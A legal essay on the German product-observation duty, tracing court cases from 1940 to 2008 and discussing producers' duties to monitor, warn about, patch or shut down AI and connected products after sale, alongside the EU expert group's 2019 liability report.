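# Germany's product-observation duty and the monitoring and updating of AI after sale

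## How German courts created a duty to watch products after sale, 1940 to 1987

Under German tort law, a producer must keep monitoring its products after selling them and respond to dangers that come to light. Lawyers call this the product-observation duty (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*). Judges developed it case by case from a general provision of the Civil Code, in disputes over taxi brakes, a poultry vaccine, orchard fungicides and a motorcycle.

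Once those goods had left the factory, their producers had little control over them. Producers can keep more control over software. Brenner (2025), in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter*, a study of the duty in the digital age, describes how security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet through a flaw in its infotainment system. An update then provided a first remedy. Connected products can send their producer data about their condition, and the producer can use the connection to warn the user, correct the software or switch the product off. Some AI systems also continue to learn in use. The more control a producer keeps over a product after sale, the harder it is to justify fixing its responsibility as of the day of sale. The observation duty is a part of German liability law that extends beyond that day.

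### Section 823(1) BGB and the four areas of duty

The duty rests on section 823(1) of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB). Under this provision, anyone who unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right, whether intentionally or negligently, must pay damages. The provision is harder to apply to a producer than to a driver who runs into a pedestrian, because the injury happens later, while somebody else is using the product. Brenner explains that the injury alone therefore does not make the producer liable. A court must also find that the producer breached a duty of care.

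German courts first developed such duties (*Verkehrspflichten*) outside product cases. Whoever creates a danger, or allows one to persist, must take the necessary and reasonable precautions to protect others from harm. But nobody has a duty to control a danger they have no means of controlling. Precautions need only be what a prudent person would think sufficient, since none can prevent every injury, and people who can easily see and avoid a danger must to some extent look after themselves.

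For producers, the principle has developed into four duties. Before delivery, a producer must design the product safely, manufacture each item according to the design, and instruct users about the remaining risks. The fourth duty, which Schwenzer (1987) describes in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, an article on duties to warn and recall, is to observe the product after delivery. Liability for a breach is fault-based producer liability (*Produzentenhaftung*).

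The fourth duty, to observe products after sale, matters mainly where the producer did nothing wrong up to the moment of sale. Hager (1984), in *Die Kostentragung bei Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte*, pointed out that a producer who culpably sold a dangerous product already owes damages for doing so, so the injured person hardly needs the observation duty.

### The brake case of 1940

In 1940 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, decided a case about a wholesaler that imported taxi parts from the United States and assembled the vehicles in Germany (RGZ 163, 21). The brakes had a design defect, and a number of accidents followed. At first the wholesaler could not have recognised the defect, so it had breached no duty by selling the taxis. Then many customers complained. According to Schwenzer, the court held the wholesaler liable for an accident caused by the brakes because,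 once it recognised the danger, it had to do everything that could reasonably be expected of it in the circumstances to prevent the harm.

Later writers somewhat loosely treat the judgment as the origin of the observation duty. As Hager noted, the passage they cite comes from the court's examination of section 826 BGB, which concerns intentional harm contrary to good morals. The wholesaler also learned of the danger from complaints it received, without having to look for it. The case therefore supports a duty to act on known dangers, but not yet a duty to look for unknown ones.

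### The fowl-pest case of 1968

Most people injured by a product cannot show what went wrong inside the factory. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), successor to the Reichsgericht, removed much of this earlier obstacle in *Hühnerpest* (1968), the fowl-pest case (BGHZ 51, 91).

In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. A few days later the disease broke out, and more than 4,000 birds died. The farmer sued the vaccine's manufacturer for her loss. A public institute had inspected and released the batch, but the manufacturer had then poured it by hand into the bottles that the vet bought. The appeal court found that bacteria had contaminated the bottles and reactivated the killed virus.

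The farmer won at every level, but the final court, the Bundesgerichtshof, gave different reasons. The appeal court had relied on the vet's contract with the manufacturer. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this argument because the farmer was not a party to the contract and the loss was hers from the start. It also declined to introduce liability without fault, which it considered a matter for the legislature. That left tort law, under which she would ordinarily have had to prove the manufacturer's fault.

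The court reversed that burden. The injured person must still prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, and that the defect arose within the producer's sphere of organisation and risk. The producer must then show that it was not to blame. The court reasoned that a producer arranges and supervises its own processes, while an outsider cannot tell whether bad management, one worker's slip or an unforeseeable flaw caused the defect. It concluded that the producer should therefore bear the risk that the cause stays unexplained. The manufacturer's own expert had called its methods "not unsatisfactory" but had also listed improvements to the bottling that were neither technically nor financially excessive, and the court held that the manufacturer had not shown it was free of blame.

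The court had a simpler ground available. The manufacturer had infringed the Medicines Act by supplying the vaccine, and German law presumes fault when someone infringes a protective statute. The court added that the same rule of proof would apply under section 823(1) BGB alone, and this addition has shaped the law since. It left open whether small businesses should carry the same burden, but decided in 1991 that they should, in a case about salmonella at a wedding meal. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a digest of German judgments, summarises the 1991 case.

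### The apple-scab cases of 1981

On 17 March 1981, the Bundesgerichtshof decided two cases about apple scab, a fungal disease (BGHZ 80, 186 and BGHZ 80, 199). Fruit growers had sprayed their trees with the fungicides Derosal and Benomyl, but the fungus had become resistant and the sprays no longer worked. The growers claimed damages for the harm to their fruit. Unlike the vaccine, which was defective when it left the manufacturer, the fungicides failed for a reason outside the factory.

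Section 823(1) BGB did not obviously cover such a claim, because the sprays had failed to prevent damage rather than caused it. The court accepted that a producer can be liable for an ineffective product if the user's reliance on it kept them from using another that would have worked. A product that loses its effect after sale can therefore trigger the producer's duties, as can one that turns out to be poisonous.

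The court then defined the producer's duties after sale. According to Schwenzer, producers, especially those of mass-market goods, must observe their products for harmful properties not yet known and learn of other dangerous consequences of their use. They must also continuously follow scientific and technical progress in their field. These duties go well beyond the brake case, since a producer that has received no complaints may still be in breach if it failed to read scientific literature containing evidence of resistance.

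The cases also settled how the duty relates to development risks, meaning dangers that nobody could have recognised when the product went on the market, given the state of science and technology. Fault-based liability does not cover harm from such dangers while they remain unrecognisable. Schwenzer gives the example of substances that scientists thought harmless in the 1960s and later classed as carcinogenic. Once a danger becomes recognisable, the producer must at least warn, and Schwenzer considered this a separate duty, specific to the period after sale. Three years earlier, Hager had still recorded a disagreement over whether the duty to observe was independent or merely continued the duty to instruct.

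### The Honda case of 1986

The courts had so far required producers to watch only their own goods, but the decision of 9 December 1986 (BGHZ 99, 167) extended the duty to goods made by other firms. Klinger (1998) describes the case in *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht bezüglich Fremdzubehörteilen*, a dissertation on third-party accessories. A young man was riding a Honda Gold Wing on the motorway from Nuremberg to Munich, in dry weather, at 140 to 150 kilometres an hour. At the end of a gentle downhill bend, the motorcycle went out of control and struck the central barrier, with no other vehicle involved. He died at the scene. The cause was a handlebar fairing, fitted after the motorcycle was sold, that reduced the front wheel's grip at high speed.

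Honda had neither made nor sold the fairing, but the rider's parents, as his heirs, claimed damages from Honda and its German distributor. They argued that the companies had breached their observation duty by failing to warn riders in time. The Bundesgerichtshof held that the accessory's maker is primarily responsible for a safe combination, but that the producer of the main product must also guard against the danger because it comes partly from that product. The producer must observe accessories that are necessary for its product, those it has made provision for, and those so commonly used that riders will predictably fit them. If it has a concrete reason for suspicion, it may have to test the accessory itself. The court placed these duties on the distributor as well because, as Schwenzer notes, it was Honda's only representative on the German market.

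Car makers objected strongly. Hollmann, whose criticism Klinger reports, argued that no manufacturer could monitor the whole accessories market, and that the ruling shifted liability from the maker of the dangerous part to the vehicle manufacturer. Commentators also disagreed about the court's legal basis. The court had generalised from rules on medicines and medical devices, under which a manufacturer must tell users about interactions with other products, even products that appear later. Some thought this a fair way to fill a gap, since general product liability law had no statutory rules for the period after sale. Lorenz and others thought the rules were specific to medicine and could not justify a duty for motorcycle manufacturers.

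Klinger conceded that Honda could not have inferred this duty from the earlier cases, but defended the courts' power to impose new duties retroactively, provided that producers can fulfil them and they are not economically senseless. That condition seems right, and the judgment can meet it because common use is a real restriction. A producer needs to know only the fairings that many of its customers fit. The extension matters for software because programs routinely run alongside other firms' programs, and a combination that was safe one month may not be safe the next.

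### What observation involves, and what the injured person must prove

German lawyers divide the duty into passive and active observation. Passive observation means collecting and evaluating the complaints and accident reports that reach the producer. Active observation means looking for information about dangers. The brake case depended on passive observation. The apple-scab rule that a producer must follow science and technology is the clearest statement of active observation.

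Klinger describes both kinds of observation as a systematic check on how the product performs in practice, with standing arrangements to gather and assess information so that the producer learns of problems promptly and in full. Relevant information includes customers' reports, the frequency of accidents and new research into hazards. Competitors' similar products are also relevant, but only so far as they may reveal a danger that both products share. The producer must also take account of misuse unless it is quite unlikely.

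How much a firm must do depends on the case. Hager found no abstract standard in the judgments except that the duty grows with the severity of the threatened harm. A maker of brakes, for example, must monitor its products more closely than a maker of garden chairs. This flexibility let the courts extend the duty from taxis to fungicides, but it also means that a producer cannot know in advance how much monitoring will be enough.

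In the apple-scab judgments, the court placed a heavier burden of proof on the injured person than it had in the fowl-pest case. The judgments distinguish outer care, which is the conduct that the situation objectively required, from inner care, which is whether the producer could recognise and meet that requirement. For defects in design, manufacture and the original instructions, the producer must prove that it breached neither. According to Hager, for a failure of observation the injured person must prove the breach of outer care before the burden passes to the producer.

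A grower would have to show that reports of resistance existed before he sprayed, and that a careful producer would have found them and reacted. He would also have to prove causation, meaning that a timely reaction would have spared him the loss. The court reasoned that the difficulty behind the fowl-pest rule does not arise after sale, since anyone can learn about a product's dangers from generally accessible sources.

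That is a fair point about published science, but a much weaker one about complaints, which are kept in the producer's own files. Hager raised a related doubt about instructions given at the time of sale, because public sources may contain very little about a new product that only one firm has developed. The information imbalance is greater for connected products, since the most informative evidence may be operating data that only the producer receives.

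### Strict liability and the moment of placing on the market

While the courts were developing these duties, legislators were developing product liability separately. Voigt's *Produkthaftung* (2026) traces product liability from judge-made law, through special German statutes for particular kinds of product, to the European directive of 1985 (85/374/EEC). According to Best's *A Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products* (2002), the directive aimed to harmonise strict liability for defective products across the member states. Germany implemented it in the Product Liability Act of 1989, which took effect at the start of 1990.

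Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may justifiably expect, so a soda-water bottle that bursts because of a hairline crack is defective even if no technique could have detected the crack.

This advantage is limited because courts judge a product by the safety expected when the producer placed it on the market. A better product that appears later does not make the earlier one defective. The producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market or, under the development risk defence, if scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover it. The claim expires ten years after the producer placed the individual item on the market.

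The 1989 Act does not oblige a producer to keep watching a product after sale, as Brenner also concludes. The earlier cases show how much falls outside the Act. A fungicide that worked until the fungus adapted was not defective when sold, and if it was, the development risk defence would probably protect its producer. A motorcycle that was stable until somebody fitted another firm's fairing was arguably not defective when sold either. The poultry farmer's vaccine was plainly defective, but the Act would not have helped the farmer, because it covers damage to property only if the property is of a kind ordinarily meant for private use and was mainly used that way.

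Section 15(2) of the Act, to which Klinger refers, preserves claims under other provisions, so the older liability continued alongside the new. Someone injured by a product that was sound when sold but became dangerous afterwards therefore still had to rely on section 823(1) BGB and prove that the producer had failed to monitor the product or respond to the danger.

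## From warnings to patches: what the producer must do about a danger, 1990 to today

A claimant who accuses a producer of failing to respond to a danger must show which response the law required. As Brenner notes, the apple-scab judgments of 1981 did not cover any response beyond a warning, and the extent of the duty to respond is now among the most disputed questions in German product liability.

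### The possible responses

The mildest response is to change future production. The producer owes this anyway, because each new item must meet the duty of safe design, but the change does not help people who already own the product. The minimum for them is a warning, which may include advice to stop using the product. In a recall, the producer asks for the product back to take it out of circulation. The most expensive response is to repair or replace it at the producer's cost. Some writers call all of these measures "recall". Brenner separates warnings, which only convey information, from measures by which the producer acts on the product itself.

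Under the general test for duties of care, a producer must take a measure only if it is necessary to avert the danger and reasonable to expect of the producer. Whether anything beyond a warning is necessary depends mainly on whether the warning would work.

The role of gravity is less clear. Some writers, including Xylander and Burckhardt, hold that a more serious danger calls for a stronger measure. Brenner replies that people who face death or serious injury have the best reason to obey a warning, so gravity mainly affects how urgent and detailed the warning must be. Cost is considered last and can excuse a producer from a necessary measure, for instance where only minor property damage threatens and repair would be very expensive. Low cost alone does not make a measure obligatory.

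### The leather-spray judgment of 1990

The Bundesgerichtshof first affirmed a duty to recall in a criminal case, on 6 July 1990 (BGHSt 37, 106). From late 1980, a maker of leather sprays received reports that users had fallen ill with coughing, breathlessness and fever, and some had fluid in the lungs. The company investigated, but nobody could identify the harmful substance. At a special meeting in May 1981, the managers decided to keep selling the sprays and to consider a recall only if tests revealed a genuine fault. They planned to improve the warnings on the cans in the meantime, but more users fell ill.

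The court largely upheld the managers' convictions for bodily harm. It reasoned that whoever puts a dangerous product on the market must prevent the harm it threatens to cause, which here meant recalling the cans already in shops and homes. The missing explanation was no defence, because the court could rule out other causes of the illnesses. A manager also could not escape liability by arguing that his colleagues would have outvoted him.

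The judgment was of limited use to civil courts. According to Brenner, the court did not say which measures count as a recall, when a warning is enough or who pays. He agrees with critics who thought it a mistake to derive a civil duty from the case. *Pflicht zum Rückruf fehlerhafter Produkte* records that several lower courts were nevertheless open to a duty to recall in the 1990s. But the Bundesgerichtshof did not address the civil question in substance until 2008.

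### The nursing-bed judgment of 2008

Malfunctioning hospital and care beds had killed several people in Germany since 1998, according to *Sicherheitsrisiken von Kranken- und Pflegebetten*, a safety notice from the Bezirksregierung Arnsberg, a regional authority. Faulty design caused many of the accidents with electrically adjustable beds, and some of the faults could start a fire.

DGUV (2009), the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, summarised a case in which a care insurance fund sued the manufacturer of beds of this kind for the cost of refitting them. The fund had provided the beds to its members for use at home. After the authorities had reported the risks of fire and of patients becoming trapped, the manufacturer refused to pay for refitting, and the fund refitted the beds at its own expense. It had no contract with the manufacturer, so it could rely only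 on tort law.

On 16 December 2008 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed the claim (BGHZ 179, 157). It accepted that the manufacturer had to counter the danger to life and health, especially since the fault lay in the design and so affected more than a few stray beds. But it held that the manufacturer did not need to refit the beds to protect the patients. The fund knew about the dangers and how to remove them, social insurance law obliged it to repair or replace unsafe beds, and the court saw no sign that the fund would neglect this obligation.

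The court relied on a distinction that also dominates the later debate about software. Section 823(1) BGB protects people's interest in keeping their life, health and property intact (the integrity interest). Contract law protects their interest in getting a usable product for the price (the equivalence interest). The manufacturer therefore did not have to provide the fund with beds that worked in every respect. A repair may serve both interests, but tort law can require it only if it is needed to protect the integrity interest.

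The result is somewhat odd because, as DGUV observed, the fund's obligation exists to help patients, yet here it relieved the manufacturer of most of its responsibility. The outcome also depended heavily on who owned the beds, and few consumers have a statutory duty to repair what they own.

### What the court left open

The court expressly left open what its principles mean for producers in general, but it named two situations where a warning may be inadequate. In the first, even a clear and detailed warning does not enable users to judge the danger and adapt to it. Brenner gives the example of products that children use, and adds a case from the recall literature in which the producer does not yet understand the fault well enough to describe it. That case matters for AI because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a harmful output.

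In the second situation, the producer has reason to expect that users will ignore the warning, even deliberately, and so endanger others. Critics such as Klindt and Wagner objected that this makes the producer's duty depend on users' laziness and treats owners who ignore warnings better than those who obey them. Brenner answers that courts apply an objective test of whether the producer had to expect disobedience, for example because people cannot easily do without the product and cannot repair it themselves. A bystander also has no say in whether the owner heeds the warning. This answer is convincing for bystanders, and it explains why the exception does not cover owners who knowingly endanger only themselves.

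Who pays for a recall also depends on the individual case. The court said it will often be enough for the producer to inform known owners and help them arrange a repair at the owners' expense. Many scholars think a recall without free repair achieves little more than a warning. Brenner argues that the producer must pay as much as it takes to get owners to cooperate.

Under the 2008 judgment, a producer's duty depends on what will avert the danger now, so it may have to repair a product even if nobody could have recognised the danger at the time of sale. The court rejected the argument by Schwenzer, Wagner and others that a producer owes more than a warning only if it was already at fault when it sold the product.

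### Whether the duty can require a patch

The Bundesgerichtshof developed this test for beds that someone had to repair on site. A software patch can remove a danger remotely, and legal scholars disagree about whether section 823(1) BGB can oblige a producer to supply one.

Those who doubt that producers must supply patches start from the integrity interest. They argue that a device that nobody uses, or that the producer has switched off, cannot injure anyone, so a warning or a shutdown fulfils the producer's duty. In their view, the buyer's wish to keep using the device is a matter for the contract with the seller. Brenner attributes this position to Schmid and finds similar arguments in Heydn and in Rockstroh and Kunkel. Digitaler Neustart, a working group of the German states' justice ministers, was also sceptical in 2019, partly because producers would pass the cost of free updates on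 to buyers. Meents and Obradovic argue more narrowly that a warning can be enough even where a patch is technically possible.

Supporters of a duty to patch stress cost and effectiveness. Wagner argues that a patch costs far less than a workshop repair and that the producer must write it anyway for the units it is still selling. Hinze and Eichelberger point out that a patch removes the cause of the danger, while a warning only draws attention to it. Raue argues that scrapping working hardware because its software has become unsafe is no solution for owners or the economy.

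Brenner reaches the supporters' conclusion but rejects their reasoning. Tort law does not require the best available measure, so a producer does not have to provide a patch merely because it works better than a warning. He asks instead whether a warning would fail under the 2008 criteria, and gives several reasons why it often would.

A public warning about a security flaw also alerts attackers, and may prompt the attacks it was meant to prevent. A message on the device's own screen is safer, but news of the flaw soon spreads through internet forums. Users' lack of technical knowledge is a weaker objection to warnings. Most people would not understand a warning about a "buffer overflow", but the producer can explain in plain words what a hacker could do.

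Many users will also ignore a warning and keep using the product. Raue's example is Windows XP, which still had a market share of almost 15 per cent a year after Microsoft announced the end of security updates. Brenner considers this fairly rational, because people receive countless security warnings and rarely notice any harm from ignoring them. Yet attackers can combine many infected computers to bring down other people's servers. Brenner finds such carelessness less understandable where hacking could cause physical injury, as with a car. For those cases, he argues that users depend on the producer, because usually only the producer can correct the code and people will not readily give up a computer, a refrigerator or a washing machine.

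He concludes that the duty will regularly require producers of software and connected products to supply security patches, but not updates that merely preserve or improve functions. He reaches this conclusion by applying the nursing-bed test, and the Bundesgerichtshof has not laid down such a rule for software. His is still the better reading of the 2008 judgment, because the care fund could have its beds refitted without the manufacturer, whereas the owner of a device with faulty code usually has nobody else to turn to. The contractual right to updates in section 327f BGB is not a substitute, because it protects only consumers, and only against their contractual partner, so it does not help an injured passer-by.

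### An invented comparison

Suppose a producer has sold 10,000 automatic garage doors that sometimes fail to stop when somebody is underneath. In one version, the cause is a faulty relay, which a technician must replace for €120. In the other, it is a programming error in a connected door, and the patch costs €150,000 to write and test, plus €1 per door to deliver. All the figures, including those for owners' behaviour, are invented.

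| | Faulty relay | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Doors still in dangerous use after a warning | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Doors made safe by the repair or patch | 7,000 | 9,200 |
| Doors still dangerous afterwards | 3,000 | 800 |
| Total cost | €840,000 | €160,000 |
| Cost per door made safe | €120 | about €17 |

The first two steps of the legal test give the same result in both versions. The doors threaten life and health, and a warning is inadequate because thousands of owners ignore it and endanger other people.

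Any competent technician can replace a relay, so it might be enough for the producer to tell owners what to do and help them arrange the work at their own expense. But only the producer can supply the patch. It is also cheaper. A court might hesitate to make the producer pay €840,000 for new relays, but would be unlikely to hesitate over €160,000 for a patch. If the producer needs the patch anyway for doors it is still selling, supplying it to existing owners adds only €10,000.

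The patch's low price matters only because not every owner disconnected the door after the warning. If they all had, nobody would be in danger, and section 823(1) BGB would not require the patch even if it were free.

A patch also cannot fix many hardware faults. In 2016 Intel hoped to fix its overheating Basis Peak smartwatch with a software update, but then had to recall the watch.

### Shutdowns and users who do not install updates

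The producer could also make the connected doors safe by switching them off remotely. Samsung did something similar in 2017 because some owners of the fire-prone Galaxy Note 7 had ignored the recall. It used an update to stop the phones from charging. If only safety counts, it is hard to see why a producer should have to do more.

Brenner bases his answer on the owner's property right. An update changes data stored on the owner's device, which German law treats as a physical interference, and a shutdown also prevents the owner from using the device. Without consent or another justification, the producer would itself infringe section 823(1) BGB by taking either measure, and Brenner does not count an unlawful measure as effective.

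One possible justification is section 228 BGB, which allows a person to damage another's property to avert a danger that comes from it, if the damage is necessary and proportionate. Brenner derives a sequence of measures from this. The producer first offers a patch. If the owner does not install it, or the danger is too urgent to wait, the producer may impose it, normally after giving notice. The producer may disable the whole product only as a last resort against serious dangers, and not if disabling one function would be enough.

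The property argument does little to rule out a shutdown of the many AI systems that run on their provider's servers. Brenner also concludes that a producer does not infringe the owner's property by withdrawing a server on which the product depends, since owning a device includes no right to somebody else's server. Users who want such a service to continue would have to rely on their contracts.

A patch does not make a product safe until somebody installs it. Brenner cites a figure that 60 per cent of attacks on IT systems in 2019 exploited flaws for which a patch was already available. Research by Vaniea, Rader and Wash helps to explain why people do not install updates. Some are content with the version they have, some have had earlier updates change things they liked, and some cannot tell whether an update matters. An owner who ignores the producer's requests to install a patch may lose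 some or all of any compensation for a forced shutdown. Losing compensation does not protect bystanders, so the producer may have to do more than offer a patch where other people are at risk.

### Observing AI systems in use

A producer can patch only the dangers it knows about. The courts have decided that it must evaluate complaints and follow published research, but applying these rules to operating data rests on legal scholarship. Brenner treats evaluating data that the producer already collects as passive observation. An AI developer that receives incident reports, or records of users overriding the system, would therefore have to examine them for signs of danger. A duty to collect more data would extend active observation. Because the available data is almost endless, he considers limiting such a duty to samples of safety-relevant data.

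Data protection law also limits monitoring. Where operating data relate to an identifiable person, the producer needs a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Sampling fits these rules better than continuous recording but may miss rare failures, and there is no simple way to resolve that conflict.

Observation matters more for systems that learn in use, because tests before sale reveal less about their later behaviour. In Brenner's view, putting such a system on the market is not in itself a breach of duty, and section 823(1) BGB does not make the producer liable for the risk of autonomy as such. A claim then rests mainly on the producer's conduct after sale.

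Learning also makes it harder for the producer to choose a response. If each device learns separately, only some may become dangerous, and owners whose device has always worked well are more likely to dismiss a warning. They would have less reason to dismiss one about an ordinary security flaw, which is present in every copy of a program. A single patch may also not suit every device. Any patch can introduce new errors, and a producer that retrains a model has to check that previously safe behaviour is still safe.

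Many AI products contain components from other firms. The Honda judgment settled that a producer must watch for dangers from common accessories, and Brenner extends its reasoning to programs that other firms connect through an open interface. For built-in components, he argues that a producer without its own programmers must secure patches through its contract with the supplier, and cannot excuse itself simply by saying that it is unable to provide them. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a medical assistant on another developer's model would need a contractual right to corrections or a way to replace the model.

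No fixed period limits any of these duties. Brenner distinguishes the duty to observe from the duty to respond, which can weaken over time from recall to warning. This change may come when development and sales end, or when the product's expected life ends. While the product is on sale, the producer has to write patches for new units anyway and can hardly call it unreasonable to share them with existing owners. The difficult cases are products that people keep using after sales end, as they may do for many years with a heating system or a car.

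## How the EU expert report of 2019 applied monitoring duties to AI

The observation duty that German courts developed applies only under German law. In March 2018 the European Commission set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to examine, among other things, whether liability law across the EU could cope with AI. In its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, the group proposed that producers should have to monitor their products after sale and should be strictly liable for some defects that appear later, including those caused by a missing update.

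### The experts and their task

Sixteen experts wrote the report as the New Technologies Formation, one of the group's two panels. They met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied cases such as autonomous cars, smart homes, drones and healthcare applications. The Commission invited them to recommend changes to national or EU law, but only on liability outside contracts. Their task did not include product safety rules.

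The report's 34 findings are recommendations with no legal force. According to a notice at the front, the report gives its authors' views, not the Commission's.

### What the 1985 directive left out

According to the experts, the drafters of the 1985 Product Liability Directive had in mind a physical object that the producer places on the market once and then no longer controls. Because the directive focuses on that moment, it excludes claims for anything the producer adds later through an update or upgrade. It also contains no duty to monitor products after sale.

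AI systems fit this model badly because the producer may keep changing them through updates. The experts recognised, however, that the producer may share control with others, since a system may depend on other firms' data, on what it learns in use and on the user's settings. They also expected the development risk defence to become much more important in practice for sophisticated AI products.

National law already filled part of the gap. The experts noted that in most member states, the producer of a smart-home device may also be liable under general tort law for faulty updates and for failing to monitor the device after sale. But tort law differs considerably between member states, so the outcome often depends on which country's law applies.

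### Finding 14: strict liability while the producer controls updates

Finding 14 would extend strict product liability to defects that appear after the producer placed the product on the market, as long as the producer still controlled updates or upgrades. The experts reasoned that a later defect may come from something the producer does to the product, such as a faulty update, or from its failure to act. They wanted both to count as product defects, even where another firm supplies the updates on the producer's behalf.

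A missing update would count only if the product needed it to maintain the expected level of safety and the producer was obliged to supply updates at the time. A missing update that would merely have added functions would not count.

The second condition depends on an obligation to supply updates, but finding 14 neither creates that obligation nor says how long it lasts. The experts pointed to two EU directives of 2019 on consumer contracts. Under the directive on the sale of goods, a seller is liable for updates for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect them. But the seller is often not the producer, and a producer that sells through shops could argue that it had no obligation to supply updates. In Germany, a tort-law duty to patch could create that obligation, if the courts recognise such a duty.

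The experts were also inconsistent about the development risk defence. Their finding rules it out, but their explanation would deny it only where the producer could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. A producer can nearly always predict this for a system that learns in use, so the difference matters mainly for more conventional products.

### Finding 17(b): a duty to monitor

Under finding 17(b), producers should have to "adequately monitor the product after putting it into circulation". A producer that failed to do so would be liable for fault, and the experts intended this liability to supplement strict liability.

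An invented example shows how the two proposals would work together. A firm sells a connected boiler in 2020 and must supply updates until 2026. In 2022 it sends out a faulty update, and the boiler overheats and injures the owner. Under finding 14, the owner does not have to prove fault. The same is true if new malware appears in 2024, the firm issues no patch and an attacker overheats the boiler, provided that the boiler needed the patch to be as safe as people could expect. If the malware appears only in 2028, finding 14 no longer covers the missing patch. The owner would then have to rely on finding 17(b) and show that the firm had failed to monitor the boiler and that proper monitoring would have led to a response, perhaps a warning, that prevented the injury.

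The experts concluded that a monitoring duty would be "of paramount importance" for emerging digital technologies. They noted that many national legal systems already impose a general duty of this kind on producers. They also pointed out that these technologies are open, meaning that the products are unfinished at the time of sale, need later updates and exchange data with other systems. The safety of such a product therefore depends on a digital environment that keeps changing, not least because new malware appears.

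The experts also considered whether a court should presume that a producer was not at fault if it had complied with safety rules, and decided against it. Because technology changes quickly, they thought that providers must monitor the market and react to new threats faster than any rulemaker could. A firm that met cybersecurity rules could therefore still be at fault for ignoring attacks that emerged after the rules were written.

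The experts explained well why monitoring matters more for these products, since no test before sale can cover malware that does not yet exist. They gave much less guidance on how much monitoring a producer owes. They did not define "adequately" or use the German legal distinction between passive and active observation.

The experts were more specific about proof. In the apple-scab judgments, the Bundesgerichtshof left the injured person to prove that the producer had failed to observe its product. Finding 27 would reverse the burden of proving fault where the injured person would otherwise face disproportionate difficulty or cost. The experts listed failures of monitoring among the breaches that a producer might have to disprove. They also wanted producers to build logging into their products where appropriate and proportionate. If the logs were missing, or the producer refused reasonable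 access to them, the court would presume that they would have supported the claim. For connected products, these rules would answer much of the objection that the producer may hold the best evidence of a danger.

### The autopilot example

The experts illustrated the division of duties with an airline that buys a plane from its producer. The autopilot has a new AI element that may, in very exceptional circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot disables the software manually. The airline must familiarise itself with this feature, monitor the plane, train its pilots and make sure they share their experience of the software. If it neglects these duties, it may be liable for fault, though an international agreement may limit its liability.

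The producer is primarily responsible for alerting the airline to the feature and its risks. It may also have to offer training, and it must monitor the system once it is on the market. The experts explained that operators find it harder to acquire the necessary skills as technology advances. They thought operators should still bear the risk of lacking those skills, but that it would be unfair to exempt producers from all responsibility.

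Both companies therefore have to monitor the same software, and the experts did not explain how their tasks differ. The airline could sensibly watch its own fleet while the producer compares reports from all its customers, because a fault that is very rare on any one plane may show up only in the combined figures. If the reports showed that the dangerous circumstances were more common than the producer had thought, the producer would have to tell the airline, but the experts did not discuss whether it would also have to correct the software.

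### Whether the experts relied on German law

The monitoring duty in finding 17(b) closely resembles the German one, but the experts attributed the existing duty only to "many national jurisdictions". They did not name Germany there or add a supporting footnote, and they named no country in their earlier remark about product surveillance in "most jurisdictions".

The 2019 expert report cites neither section 823 BGB nor any of the German judgments on product observation, and the word *Produktbeobachtungspflicht* does not appear in it. It does cite German law on other subjects, including the strict liability of vehicle keepers, the burden of proof in medical cases and an employer's liability for its assistants. The expert group's listed members include Georg Borges and Gerald Spindler for Germany, and Christiane Wendehorst for Austria and Germany.

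The link to German law is therefore an inference. Germany clearly belongs among the jurisdictions the experts described, and at least some of the experts must have known the German cases, but nothing in the report shows that they took the German duty as their model. The report also does not support the view that German tort law requires patches, because the experts did not discuss that question.

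### From monitoring to patching

Finding 17(b) does not specify what a producer must do about a danger it discovers. It is reasonable to read a duty to respond into the finding, because monitoring would be pointless without one and the experts' remark about reacting to new threats supports this reading. But a warning is also a response, and the experts gave no equivalent of the nursing-bed test for deciding when a warning is not enough.

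The report instead deals with missing updates under finding 14, which makes the producer pay for the harm if a required patch is missing but does not itself order the producer to supply one. The injured person would have to show that the product needed the update to be as safe as expected, but would not have to show that a warning would have failed. The liability lasts only while the producer controls updates and is obliged to supply them. Together, the two findings support liability for missing safety patches during that period, but not a general duty to patch every product still in use.

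Making strict liability depend on control could also tempt a producer to give up control early to limit its liability. The fault-based duty in Finding 17(b) has no such condition, which is a good reason to keep it alongside strict liability.

Four of the experts returned to the subject in a paper for the European Law Institute, an independent body that advises on European legislation. In *European Commission's Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022) wrote that if a product was safe when sold but later begins to endanger consumers, the producer must continue to monitor developments and take appropriate corrective measures, in the worst case a full recall. They derived this obligation from product safety law and noted that national law had so far determined whether a breach leads to damages. They suggested that the EU consider harmonising this liability.

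This comes closer to a duty to patch, since a patch is an obvious corrective measure for faulty software. On strict liability, however, Koch and colleagues proposed a rule that seems narrower than finding 14. A producer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after its most recent update. The producer would still be liable for a faulty update, but the rule might excuse a producer that stopped supplying updates.

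### Criticism of the report

The most detailed criticism of the report was *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2021), published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Bertolini and Episcopo approved of the monitoring duty, calling it "commendable" to extend the duties of producers, sellers and providers into the period after the contract. But several of their objections to other parts of the report affect how well such a duty would work.

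Bertolini and Episcopo first object that "AI and other emerging technologies" is not a meaningful category for legislation. It covers robot vacuum cleaners, medical expert systems and trading software, which raise different problems and may need different rules. They would regulate each class of application separately, as legislators have done with drones. The Expert Group had itself warned that no single solution could suit every risk, and Koch and colleagues repeated in 2022 that no "one size fits all" solution is suitable for AI. But Bertolini and Episcopo had already argued that the experts contradicted their own warning by distinguishing only between high-risk and low-risk technologies, without workable criteria for telling them apart.

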